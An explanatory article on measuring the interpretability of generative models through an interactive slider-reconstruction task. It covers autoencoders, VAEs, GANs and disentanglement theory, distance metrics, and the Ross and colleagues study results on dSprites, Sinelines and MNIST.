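# Testing whether people understand a generative model by asking them to reconstruct its outputs

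## What does it mean for a generative model to be interpretable?

A generative model is a computer program, today usually a trained neural network, that produces data such as pictures, sounds, curves or text. Many models build each output from a short list of numbers, called latent factors. The factors are interpretable if people can work out what each one does to the output. One way to check is to attach the factors to sliders, show a person an output the model can make, and ask them to reproduce it with the sliders. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a measurement in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*.

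Their motive was practical, since science and medicine hold large stores of unlabelled data. A generative model needs no labels, and it can compress records with thousands of measurements into a few axes along which the records differ. But a medical researcher gains little insight from an axis if she can't tell what it means.

### From a few numbers to a picture

A program can draw one white shape on a black square from four numbers: the shape's size s, rotation r, horizontal position h and vertical position v. If z = (s, r, h, v) is the list of these numbers and x is the finished picture, the program is a function g such that x = g(z). The picture is much larger than the list. For example, each image in dSprites, a standard test dataset of simple shapes in this field, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels but is determined by five factors: the four above and the kind of shape. To make a new picture,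 we sample z at random from a chosen probability distribution, called the prior, and compute g(z).

The person who wrote the drawing program knows what its inputs mean. Ross and colleagues use the term "ground-truth model" for a model like this, whose factors are by construction the properties that produced the data. A network trained only on pictures receives many examples of x, with no label marking one image as a rotated copy of another. Training has to determine both the function g and the factors that go into it.

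### How four kinds of model obtain their factors

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, L(x, dec(enc(x))), which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. After training, the decoder serves as g, and the numbers in z are the latent factors. Because the objective depends only on the reconstruction, training can produce any code from which the decoder can rebuild the image, even if a person could make no sense of the individual factors.

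The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, adds a constraint. Its encoder returns a probability distribution over the values of z that could have produced the image, and training minimises

E[L(x, dec(z))] + KL(enc(x) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term is the expected reconstruction error. In the other term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and p(z) is the prior, typically an independent bell curve for each factor. This term is a penalty that keeps the codes close to the prior, so an image's code can depart from it only where doing so reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

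Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, took that penalty apart. Averaged over the training data, it is a sum of three quantities: the information that z carries about which training example it came from, the departure of each single factor from its own prior, and the total correlation,

KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … ),

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The total correlation is zero exactly when the factors are statistically independent, so that knowing one of them gives no information about the others. Their model, the beta-TCVAE, multiplies this one quantity by a weight β larger than 1 and leaves the rest of the VAE objective alone. The bet is that properties which vary independently in the data will end up in separate factors. Chen and colleagues conceded that there had been no strong evidence for this link. In the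 models they trained themselves, low total correlation and well-separated factors did go together.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) describes two models that are trained together. A generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. Training improves the discriminator's estimates and also changes the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. The latent factors of a GAN are its random inputs, and training gives them whatever effects happen to produce convincing images.

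Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *InfoGAN* that this freedom allows a generator to mix its inputs so thoroughly that no single one corresponds to anything a viewer could name. Their variant reserves a few inputs as a code and adds a term to the objective for the mutual information between code and image, which is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code. When they trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one code with ten settings came to select the digit most of the time, while two continuous codes controlled its slant and width. In a GAN trained without the extra term, changing the ten-way code had no clear meaning.

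### Entangled and disentangled factors

What InfoGAN achieved on the digits is usually called disentanglement. The goal goes back at least to Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), who observed in *Representation Learning* that the explanatory factors behind data tend to change independently, and recommended separating as many of them as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, illustrates the idea with a face. When the pose changes, exactly one component of the representation should change, while the components for eye colour and hair length stay the same.

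That description goes from image to factors. The opposite direction matters more to a person using sliders, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines disentanglement in that direction. Under its definition, varying one learned factor changes the output exactly as varying the corresponding source factor would. In the drawing program, the size slider changes only the shape's size.

Factors are entangled when one control changes several properties at once. A participant in the study by Ross and colleagues saw a mild case in a VAE trained on dSprites. Two of the five sliders moved the shape "in the diagonal way", so neither horizontal nor vertical position had its own slider. In a worse case, a single slider might enlarge the shape, rotate it and move it left, by amounts that depend on the positions of the other sliders.

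Whether a model is "interpretable" or "disentangled" depends on which properties someone has in mind. Cunningham notes that the field has no universal notion of disentanglement. Metrics for it generally require the true factors behind the data, which are known for artificial datasets such as dSprites but seldom for other kinds of data.

### The same pictures from different controls

It is tempting to judge a model by its pictures. The diagonal controls show why the pictures cannot settle the matter. Take the drawing program and replace the two position inputs with

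a = (h + v)/√2 and b = (h − v)/√2.

The new program computes h = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 and then draws as before. The two programs can draw exactly the same pictures, but their sliders mean different things. To move the shape one unit to the right, a user of the old program raises h by 1, while a user of the new program must raise both a and b by about 0.71. To move it one unit straight up, the user of the new program must raise a and lower b by the same amount.

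The two programs can even match in how often they produce each picture. Suppose h and v are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. Then a and b are also independent draws from that bell curve, because rotating a round cloud of points leaves it unchanged. The total correlation is zero for both pairs, so the extra penalty in the beta-TCVAE gives no reason to prefer horizontal and vertical to diagonal.

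Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the difficulty is general. For any model with two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to recombine the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, without changing the distribution of outputs. This holds even when the factors don't follow a bell curve, for example when they are uniformly distributed. A training method that uses only outputs therefore has no basis for choosing among the resulting models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives a shorter account of the result.

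The theorem covers arbitrary models, but real data may have structure that narrows the choice. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that, under certain added assumptions, the factors can be recovered from outputs alone, up to their order and a rescaling of each one. The main assumption is that, at every setting, changing different factors moves the output in perpendicular directions. Another is that all combinations of factor values can occur. The paper's example is a ball on a field, whose position can be given as (x, y) or as a distance and an angle. On a rectangular field, every permitted x can occur with every permitted y, but the greatest possible distance depends on the angle, so some combinations of distance and angle would put the ball off the field. The diagonal pair also violates this assumption, since near a corner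 the range of b shrinks with a.

This answers the impossibility result, but only for data whose underlying factors act at right angles. Whether the factors behind faces or patient records do so is an empirical question. In practice, the training method is also a poor predictor of how disentangled a model will be. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and their commentary reports that the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The random starting point and the tuning of the training mattered more. Two VAEs trained with the same method can therefore learn quite different factors, so finding out whether a particular model is interpretable requires examining that model.

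Even perfect recovery of the factors would not make a model interpretable to everyone, because people differ in what they understand. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a representation is interpretable only to a particular human. The term "intraepithelial", for example, may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to the patient. In their account, the factors must be disentangled and must also match concepts that the person already has. A slider that changed only this tissue property would be perfectly disentangled, but it would still confuse most people.

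### Measuring interpretability by what people can do

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas. Two of these ideas are useful for generative models, although he was writing mainly about models that make predictions from labelled data. A model is simulatable, in the strict sense, if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its parts, including each input, has an intuitive explanation.

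A neural decoder fails the strict test. Ross and colleagues' dSprites decoders, for example, were seven-layer networks that nobody would work through by hand. But a decoder's inputs may still have plain descriptions such as "size" or "horizontal position". When researchers in this area call a generative model interpretable, they usually mean only that people can understand how the factors affect the output, even if they can't understand how the network computes it.

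Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable when it can be explained or shown to people in terms they understand. They knew this definition was loose, and wrote that much evaluation at the time relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed matching each claim with a suitable kind of evidence. The most direct evidence comes from experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Where that is too expensive, lay people can do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Researchers can also compute a formula without involving people, which is most appropriate once human experiments have shown that the formula tracks what people understand. Disentanglement scores are formulas of this kind, but Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier work comparing them with human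 understanding.

The slider tests belong with the simplified tasks for lay people. They replace the question "is this model interpretable?" with "how well can people do this task with it?", which has a numerical answer. A model can therefore score poorly even if its designers were sure it was interpretable. However, the score can also reflect other things, such as participants' patience or the layout of the screen.

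This approach leads to two kinds of test. In a reconstruction test, the participant sees the model's current output beside a target and moves the controls until the two match. This resembles what Doshi-Velez and Kim call counterfactual simulation, in which a person says what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. In a reconstruction test, however, the participant can try a change and watch the result. In a prediction test, the participant commits to an answer. They may have to identify a factor, for example by looking at a picture and saying whether the hidden size setting is low, medium or high. Or they may be given the inputs and have to predict the model's output, as in most studies of simulatability in the looser sense of predicting a model's behaviour.

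The families require different things of participants. With the diagonal sliders, a participant who has to guess the value of a only needs to judge how far along one diagonal the shape lies, perhaps by comparing it with sample pictures. A participant who has to move the shape straight to the right must combine a and b, but may also do this by trial and error, without knowing what either slider means. When they designed their task, Ross and colleagues hypothesized that people could finish it without understanding the model, but that those who understood the factors would finish more reliably and with less wasted effort.

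## How does the interactive reconstruction task work?

Ross and colleagues call their version of the reconstruction test "interactive reconstruction". To set it up, a researcher needs a generative model g, a distribution p(Z) for sampling values of the latent factors, a permitted range for each factor, a measure d of the distance between two outputs, a threshold ε and a time limit T.

1. The program draws two settings, z and z′, independently from p(Z).
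2. It computes the outputs x = g(z) and x′ = g(z′) and shows both. The participant starts from x and has to reach the target x′.
3. The participant moves the controls. Every movement changes one component of z, and the program redraws x and updates the distance d(x, x′).
4. As soon as d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the question counts as solved, and the program draws a new pair of settings for the next one.
5. A participant who has worked on the question for time T without solving it may skip it.

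In the studies, each continuous factor had a slider and each categorical factor had a set of unlabelled radio buttons. The program converted the distance d into an agreement percentage, 100 × (1 − d), so participants tried to raise a number rather than lower one. They could view the two outputs side by side or lay one over the other with partial transparency, which had helped pilot participants make fine adjustments. When the outputs were handwritten digits, participants could also type their own label next to each control so they didn't have to remember what it did.

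Everyone first practised on a toy model that drew circles and had only two factors, radius and colour. In the online studies, participants then answered five questions per model on artificial data, or seven on handwritten digits. The networks ran in each participant's web browser, and two of the hundreds of participants reported trouble running them.

### Why every target is reachable

The target, x′ = g(z′), is an output of the same model the participant controls, so setting every control to its value in z′ reproduces the target exactly, at distance zero. The controls can always reach that setting because Ross and colleagues drew z′ from the factor values of held-out data and set each slider to range from the smallest to the largest value in those data. For InfoGAN, they took both z′ and the slider limits from the prior.

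An image taken straight from the dataset might be impossible to reconstruct. For example, a model that draws blurry digits may have no setting that reproduces a crisp handwritten 7. If a participant then failed, nobody could tell whether she had misunderstood the controls or the right setting did not exist.

The drawback of this guarantee is that each model gets its own targets. Even if two models start from the same handwritten 7, the target for each is its own rendering of that 7. The task therefore does not penalise a model for producing poor images. In the extreme case, a model that produced the same image at every setting would earn a perfect score, because the start and the target would match before the participant did anything. Completion rates should therefore be read alongside a measure of what the model can draw, and Ross and colleagues list each model's reconstruction error beside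 its scores.

The program compares outputs, not slider positions, which matters when different settings give the same output. For example, a sine wave with phase 0 is identical to one with phase 2π, so a participant who finds either has solved the question.

### The reasons for the design

Ross and colleagues wanted participants to see the whole model. They drew on a study by Kulesza and colleagues, which found that people form more accurate mental models from complete and correct explanations, even when completeness makes the explanations much more complex. A slider interface is complete because a participant can in principle try every setting of the model and see the true output.

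Ross and colleagues also wanted people to see the factors acting together. A common way to display a generative model is the latent traversal, a row of outputs in which one factor changes while the others stay fixed. A traversal can mislead when factors interact. If a curve contains a sine wave with amplitude zero, changing the frequency has no visible effect, and a viewer might conclude that the frequency control does nothing. Someone who can raise the amplitude and try the frequency again will see the curve change. The researchers cite cognitive load theory, particularly Sweller's argument that interacting elements become harder to understand when a teacher explains them separately.

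In interactive reconstruction, participants answer by operating the model, which is hard to do without looking at what the model does. Many earlier interpretability tests showed the explanation and the question in separate parts of the screen, so participants could ignore the explanation and guess.

The remaining reason is that participants should be able to tell at any moment whether their answer is right and whether their last movement brought it closer. How well the task provides this feedback depends on the distance measure, which Ross and colleagues had to define separately for each of their three datasets.

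### Three datasets and three distances

Ross and colleagues created a dataset called Sinelines for the study, partly to check whether the task also works with outputs that are not pictures. Each example is a curve of 64 points, made by adding a sine wave to a straight line:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five factors are the slope z₁, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1; the intercept z₂, drawn from a standard bell curve; the amplitude z₃ and the frequency z₄, each drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1; and the phase z₅, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. The distance is the share of points at which the two curves differ by more than 0.5, which is about 2% of the range of the data:

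d(x, x′) = (number of points with |x_t − x′_t| > 0.5) / 64.

With a threshold of 0.1, a curve counts as a match if no more than six of its 64 points are off. Those six may be off by any amount.

The same rule would fail on dSprites, because most of every picture is black. Take two white squares, each 14 pixels wide, in opposite corners of a 64 × 64 image. They differ in 2 × 196 = 392 of the 4,096 pixels, so more than 90% of the pixels agree and the question would count as solved. Ross and colleagues therefore divided the total difference by the total brightness of the two images:

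d(x, x′) = Σ|x_i − x′_i| / Σ(|x_i| + |x′_i|).

For the two squares in opposite corners, this distance is 1, the largest possible value. For crisp shapes of equal size, it is one minus the fraction of the shape that overlaps the target. The threshold of 0.1 is strict for small shapes. If the 14-pixel square sits one pixel to the side of its target, 13 of its 14 columns overlap and the distance is 0.07, which counts as a match. At two pixels, the distance is 0.14, so the participant has to keep adjusting.

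Ross and colleagues first tried this formula on the MNIST digits. Pilot participants found its behaviour confusing with models such as the beta-TCVAE, whose digits often fade gradually from white to black. The final version rounds every pixel to black or white, displays the rounded image, and computes

d(x, x′) = 1 − (pixels white in both images) / (pixels white in at least one).

The fraction on the right is called intersection-over-union. The threshold here was 0.25, which isn't directly comparable to the 0.1 used for dSprites because the two scales differ. Suppose two digits have 100 white pixels each and share 86 of them. Together they cover 114 pixels, so their intersection-over-union is 86/114, or about 75%, just enough for a match. The dSprites formula would give the same pair 86% agreement. The digit target is still easier than the 90% that dSprites required, but by less than the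 displayed percentages suggest.

| Dataset | What the distance measures | Threshold ε | Agreement needed | Time before skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinelines | share of points more than 0.5 apart | 0.1 | 90% | 30 s |
| dSprites | pixel difference relative to total brightness | 0.1 | 90% | 30 s |
| MNIST | one minus intersection-over-union | 0.25 | 75% | 45 s |

Ross and colleagues got these numbers from small pilot studies. For the digits, they hid the threshold and asked participants to align the images and say aloud when they felt "far away" and "close enough". They then looked for a value that separated the two consistently across examples. They recommend repeating this tuning for every new application, and choosing the distance, threshold and time limit together.

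The time limit was a round number, roughly twice the median time per question. Participants could continue after it ran out. The countdown was hidden, and it paused whenever a participant had been inactive for more than three seconds. In the online study on artificial data, the mean time per question exceeded 30 seconds for every model, and it was 49 seconds even for the ground-truth model on dSprites.

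### What the program records

The program saves the settings and the output every 100 milliseconds while a participant moves a control in one direction, and again whenever she reverses direction or switches to another control. Researchers can later replay a session from this record and compute new measures. Ross and colleagues used five measures.

- **Completion rate** is the share of questions that a participant solves rather than skips.
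- **Response time** is the average time that a participant spends on a question.
- **Slide distance** is the total distance that the sliders travel in a question, in units of a full slider width. Choosing a different radio button counts as 1.
- **Error AUC**, short for "area under the curve", is the mean squared difference between output and target, added up over the time spent on the question.
- **Rated difficulty** is the participant's answer, from 1 to 7, to a single question about how hard the task was. Participants gave it after finishing all the questions for a model.

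If the starting and target positions were spread evenly along five sliders, the slide distance for a direct route would average a third of a width per slider, or about 1.7 widths in total. On the ground-truth model for dSprites, participants moved the sliders 6.2 widths per question, so even there they did a good deal of searching or correcting. A short distance is not always a good sign, because a participant who gives up and waits for the chance to skip also moves the sliders very little.

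Error AUC combines speed with accuracy. In symbols, if a participant spends τ seconds on a question and the output has D points or pixels,

error AUC = ∫₀^τ (1/D) Σ (x_i(s) − x′_i)² ds,

where x(s) is the output on the screen after s seconds. Suppose a curve starts 0.8 too high at every point, which gives a mean squared difference of 0.64. A participant who leaves it there for ten seconds before correcting it accumulates 6.4 units of error, while one who corrects it after two seconds accumulates about 1.3. The size of the number depends on the scale of the data, so it can rank models trained on the same dataset but can't compare a Sinelines model with a digit model.

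Error AUC does not use the distance d that participants see. This makes a difference when d stays constant while the participant makes progress.

### When the displayed score gives no guidance

Suppose that in a Sinelines question on the ground-truth model, four factors already match and only the intercept is wrong, by 0.8. One curve then lies exactly 0.8 above the other. All 64 points differ by more than the tolerance of 0.5, so the display reads 0%. It still reads 0% as the participant reduces the gap to 0.7 and then 0.6. When the gap reaches 0.5, all 64 points fall within the tolerance and the display jumps to 100%. Until then, the display reads 0% whether the participant moves the slider the right way or the wrong way. The mean squared difference, by contrast, falls steadily from 0.64 to 0.25 as the gap narrows from 0.8 to 0.5.

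The score gives participants more guidance when the slope is the wrong factor. If the slope is off by δ, the gap at point t is δt, which is small near t = 0 and grows with t. As the participant reduces δ, more points come within 0.5 of the target, and the percentage rises gradually.

A correct move can even lower the score. Suppose t runs from 0 to 10, the intercept is 0.8 too high and the slope is 0.2 too low. The gap is 0.8 − 0.2t, which is within the tolerance between t = 1.5 and t = 6.5, so about half of the points agree. If the participant corrects the slope, the gap becomes 0.8 everywhere and the agreement drops to zero. A smoother distance, such as the mean squared difference, would not fix this, because it also rises, from about 0.37 to 0.64. A participant who understands the slope and the intercept can see that the curves are now parallel and only a vertical shift remains. A participant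 who relies on hill climbing, keeping only the changes that raise the score, would undo the correction.

On dSprites the flat region is larger. When two shapes do not overlap, every white pixel in either image counts as a difference, so the numerator of the distance equals the denominator and d = 1, whether the shapes are one pixel apart or in opposite corners. A participant who drags a shape towards its target therefore sees 0% until the two overlap. Squared error is also constant until then. With the two 14-pixel squares, 392 pixels are wrong at every position without overlap, so error AUC grows at the same rate however close the squares are.

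Participants can also watch a shape approach its target, and on Sinelines the overlay includes dotted lines that mark how far the curve may stray. The flat regions mainly hinder people who rely on the number, who may well be those who haven't worked out what the controls do. If so, a poorly chosen distance could widen the difference in scores between models that people understand and models they don't.

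In a think-aloud study by Ross and colleagues, ten people described their reasoning while they worked. Eight of them commented at least once that the agreement percentage for the digits did not match how similar the images looked. Thin pen strokes can easily cause such mismatches. If a vertical stroke is three pixels wide and sits one pixel to the side of its target, the two strokes share two of the four columns of pixels they cover. Most people would call the images nearly identical, but the agreement is 50%, below the required 75%.

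Participants mostly complained about the guidance early in a question, when changes in the percentage seemed unrelated to progress. When they reached the threshold, they usually also felt that the images were similar. The distance therefore worked reasonably well for determining when a question was solved, but less well for guiding participants towards a solution.

### Distances that follow human perception

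Ross and colleagues suggest that later studies of visual data could use a distance designed to model perceived similarity, if it runs efficiently in a browser. The best-known candidate is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They observe that distances computed pixel by pixel treat the pixels as independent. Blurring a photograph, for example, changes its appearance a lot but the pixel distance only a little.

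LPIPS compares two images by what happens inside a neural network that learned some other task, such as recognising objects. The network processes both images, and each of its layers l produces a grid of H_l × W_l positions with a list of numbers, called activations, at each position. If y_hw and y′_hw are the two lists at position (h, w), rescaled to unit length, the distance is

d(x, x′) = Σ_l 1/(H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (y_hw − y′_hw)‖².

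The weights w_l determine how much each kind of activation counts, and ⊙ multiplies each activation by its weight. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgments. They showed people a small image patch with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 such choices, at roughly three seconds each.

The networks improved moderately on pixel distance. Averaged over six test sets, plain pixel distance matched human choices 63.2% of the time, and three standard networks matched them 67.0% to 68.9% of the time before any fitting of the weights. Guessing would give 50%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so even a perfect metric could not have scored much higher than that.

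It's unclear how much LPIPS would help with slider tasks. It is based on human judgments of photograph patches, not white shapes or digits, and a Sinelines curve would first have to be drawn as an image. The formula compares activations at matching positions in the two grids, so the LPIPS distance may change little when two shapes are far apart. But activations in deeper layers depend on larger regions of the image, so the distance might start to fall before the shapes touch. A pilot could check this by sliding one shape towards another and plotting the LPIPS distance.

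Running the perceptual similarity metric in a browser looks feasible. Zhang, Isola and colleagues offer versions based on networks of 2.8, 9.1 and 58.9 megabytes, and in their software documentation, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, they recommend the 9.1-megabyte one as the fastest. The browser would have to run both the generative model and that network for each new picture as the participant drags a slider.

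Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argued in *DreamSim* that metrics like LPIPS focus on small patches and miss differences in layout, pose and content. Their metric, also called DreamSim, combines the outputs of three large vision models and adjusts them to fit human choices. It agreed with people on 96.2% of test cases. That figure can't be compared with those for LPIPS, because Fu and colleagues had removed every case on which people disagreed. They started with 100,000 sets of three images and ran ten rounds of voting in which only unanimous cases advanced, leaving about 20,000. They also discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of raters who failed a simple attention check.

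DreamSim takes a lot of computation because it runs three large models, and it may also be too tolerant of mirroring for reconstruction tasks. Fu and colleagues found that mirroring the reference image affected its decisions less than removing colour, shading or structure did. This tolerance is useful in image search, but it could lead DreamSim to count a wrong setting as a match when people must match position and rotation, among other factors.

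The newest of these metrics addresses the more basic problem that two images can be similar in one respect and different in another. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) showed people three images, asked which was the odd one out in a named aspect, such as colour, pose or background, and gathered more than a million votes. Two randomly chosen votes on the same question agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. LPIPS matched human votes 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, since both give one answer regardless of the aspect. Wang and colleagues then trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge similarity in whatever aspect a user names. It came within 2.8 percentage points of the human agreement rate.

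This metric takes much more computation than LPIPS or DreamSim, so it is poorly suited to a display that has to update many times a second. It would also change the task, because showing "position 40%, rotation 90%" would give participants the names of the properties they are supposed to discover by moving the sliders.

Researchers could also ask people whether each final output matches its target. A study the size of the online MNIST experiment, with 105 participants answering seven questions each, would produce 735 final images. If five people rated each image, at the three seconds per rating that Zhang and colleagues measured, the work would take about three hours in total, plus time for extra votes to replace those of careless raters. That is practical, but it can only happen after the session. The task would still need a computed distance to update the score as the slider moves and to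 determine when a question ends.

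## Does the task separate interpretable models from uninterpretable ones?

People usually test a new measuring instrument on something whose value they already know. Interpretability has no agreed unit, so Ross and colleagues instead chose models that they had good reason to rank in advance from easy to hard to understand, and checked whether people's scores on the task followed that ranking.

### A difference known in advance

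On the two artificial datasets, the easy model was the ground-truth model. For Sinelines, this was the formula behind the curves. For dSprites, the original drawing code wasn't available, so Ross and colleagues trained a decoder to draw each picture from its true factors. The hard model was a plain autoencoder, whose training doesn't encourage the factors to be meaningful, and they expected a VAE to fall in between. All three models had five factors, so the number of factors can't explain a difference in scores.

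Ross and colleagues supported the assumed ranking with a disentanglement score. The ground-truth models scored 1.00, the VAEs 0.40, and the autoencoders 0.14 on dSprites and 0.21 on Sinelines. The researchers also asked three graduate students to think aloud while trying the tasks. One worked out all five controls of the dSprites ground-truth model during the first question, but couldn't say what the autoencoder's controls did. Another, using the Sinelines VAE, soon found one slider for slope and one for vertical position, but had trouble pinning down the "squiggliness" of the curve.

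People did better with the ground-truth model than with the autoencoder. If they hadn't, the task would have been useless as a measure of interpretability. But these two models are extremes, so the task might still fail to rank two models of middling quality, which is what a researcher choosing between training methods usually needs.

### Results on the artificial data

Fifteen people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, did the reconstruction task on each dataset. Each worked with all three models in random order and answered five questions per model, so every average below comes from 75 questions. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model, meaning the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally hard.

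| Dataset | Measure | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Completion rate | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.0000006 |
| dSprites | Rated difficulty (1–7) | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 0.00002 |
| dSprites | Error AUC (thousands) | 55.8 | 60.1 | 23.6 | 0.0003 |
| dSprites | Slide distance (widths) | 13.6 | 12.8 | 6.2 | 0.01 |
| dSprites | Response time (s) | 81 | 97 | 49 | 0.006 |
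| Sinelines | Completion rate | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.00002 |
| Sinelines | Rated difficulty (1–7) | 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.0007 |
| Sinelines | Error AUC (thousands) | 163.5 | 59.6 | 52.0 | 0.0007 |
| Sinelines | Slide distance (widths) | 7.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Sinelines | Response time (s) | 99 | 53 | 70 | 0.1 |

Completion rates followed the predicted order on both datasets, and the gaps were large. On dSprites, the average participant solved fewer than one of the five autoencoder questions and almost four of the five ground-truth questions.

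Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across all their experiments. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 of these would be false positives even if no real differences existed. They therefore applied the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by 435 to get a threshold of 0.00011. The difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model meets this threshold on both datasets, and the difference in rated difficulty meets it on dSprites. Participants also rated the VAE significantly harder than the ground-truth model on dSprites (p = 0.00008). The differences in error AUC between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model narrowly miss the threshold on both datasets, as does the difference in rated difficulty on Sinelines.

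The threshold is very strict for a study of this size. With 15 people, a difference between two models passes only if its average is about 1.4 times its standard deviation across participants. Many of the 435 tests are also unrelated to the central prediction that people would do better with the ground-truth model than with the autoencoder. Correcting only for the ten tests of that prediction in the table gives a threshold of 0.005. Completion rate, rated difficulty and error AUC then pass on both datasets, while slide distance and response time fail on both. Those two measures are also ambiguous on Sinelines, where people were somewhat faster and moved the sliders less with the VAE than with the ground-truth model.

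The evidence about the VAE is weaker. Its completion rates lie in the middle, but none of the four differences from the models above and below it meets the 0.00011 significance threshold (the p-values run from 0.0009 to 0.006). In rated difficulty and error AUC, it was close to the autoencoder on dSprites but close to the ground-truth model on Sinelines. The students' comments suggest this is because the Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for slope and vertical position, whereas the dSprites VAE had the diagonal position sliders described earlier, which forced the student who used them to experiment.

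A completion rate such as 0.5 also has to be compared with the rates of other models on the same data, with the same threshold and time limit, to be informative. People failed a quarter of the dSprites questions even with the ground-truth model, and they solved a third of the Sinelines questions with an autoencoder whose controls made little sense to them.

Adding participants would not show whether the results hold for other networks, because Ross and colleagues tested only one trained network for each method on each dataset. Locatello and colleagues had found that the random starting point of training can matter more than the method, so another VAE trained in the same way might have scored quite differently. The p-values describe only how far the results would hold for other people using these same networks.

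### Results on handwritten digits

The MNIST digits have no ground-truth model, because nobody knows which factors produced people's handwriting. For this dataset, Ross and colleagues treated the task as validated and used it to compare training methods that researchers believed, without evidence from users, to differ in interpretability.

The five methods were the plain autoencoder, the VAE, InfoGAN, the beta-TCVAE and a semi-supervised variant of the beta-TCVAE. The semi-supervised variant had an extra factor with ten settings, which represented the labeled digit in each image during training. This left the other factors free to describe the style of the writing. Ross and colleagues expected this model to do best.

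Each participant saw only one model this time and answered seven questions, with 15 participants per model. The last column gives each model's reconstruction error on digits that were not in its training data.

| Model | Completion rate | Rated difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 factors | 0.38 | 5.6 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| VAE, 5 factors | 0.40 | 5.9 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
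| InfoGAN, 5 factors | 0.51 | 5.7 | 21.3 | – |
| Beta-TCVAE, 5 factors | 0.62 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised, 5 factors | 0.73 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder, 10 factors | 0.35 | 5.3 | 47.8 | 7.2 |
| Semi-supervised, 10 factors | 0.71 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 20.7 |

The completion rates fall in the order that the disentanglement literature would predict, but the statistical support is weaker than on the artificial data. Between the five-factor autoencoder and the semi-supervised model, only the difference in error AUC passes the corrected threshold; the differences in completion rate (p = 0.0006) and rated difficulty (p = 0.001) do not. Comparing separate groups of people is less precise, since one group may happen to be more patient or more skilled. Ross and colleagues also kept only participants who had solved at least one question, which probably makes the hardest models look more interpretable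 than they are.

Neighbouring models are even harder to tell apart. A t-test calculated from the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 for the difference in completion rate between the beta-TCVAE and the autoencoder, and about 0.25 for the difference between the beta-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model. The VAE did no better than the plain autoencoder, although many researchers regard it as more interpretable.

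People solved far more of the beta-TCVAE's questions than the autoencoder's, yet its mean error AUC is slightly worse, at 16.0 against 15.7. Its median is better, at 10.5 against 14.5. Error AUC has no upper limit, because error accumulates for as long as a participant works on a question, so a few people who struggle for a long time can raise the mean. If 13 of the 15 participants had scored 10.5 and the other two 52, for example, the median would be 10.5, the mean 16.0 and the standard deviation about 14, all close to the published figures. The typical participant therefore had less trouble with the beta-TCVAE than with the autoencoder, but a few had much more.

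### From five factors to ten

Doubling the number of factors barely changed the average completion rates, but the medians changed more. The autoencoder's median fell from three of seven questions to one, the lowest score a retained participant could have, and the semi-supervised model's rose from five to six. The autoencoder's error AUC tripled, but even this increase did not meet the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.002). Ross and colleagues did not run the ten-factor beta-TCVAE on Mechanical Turk.

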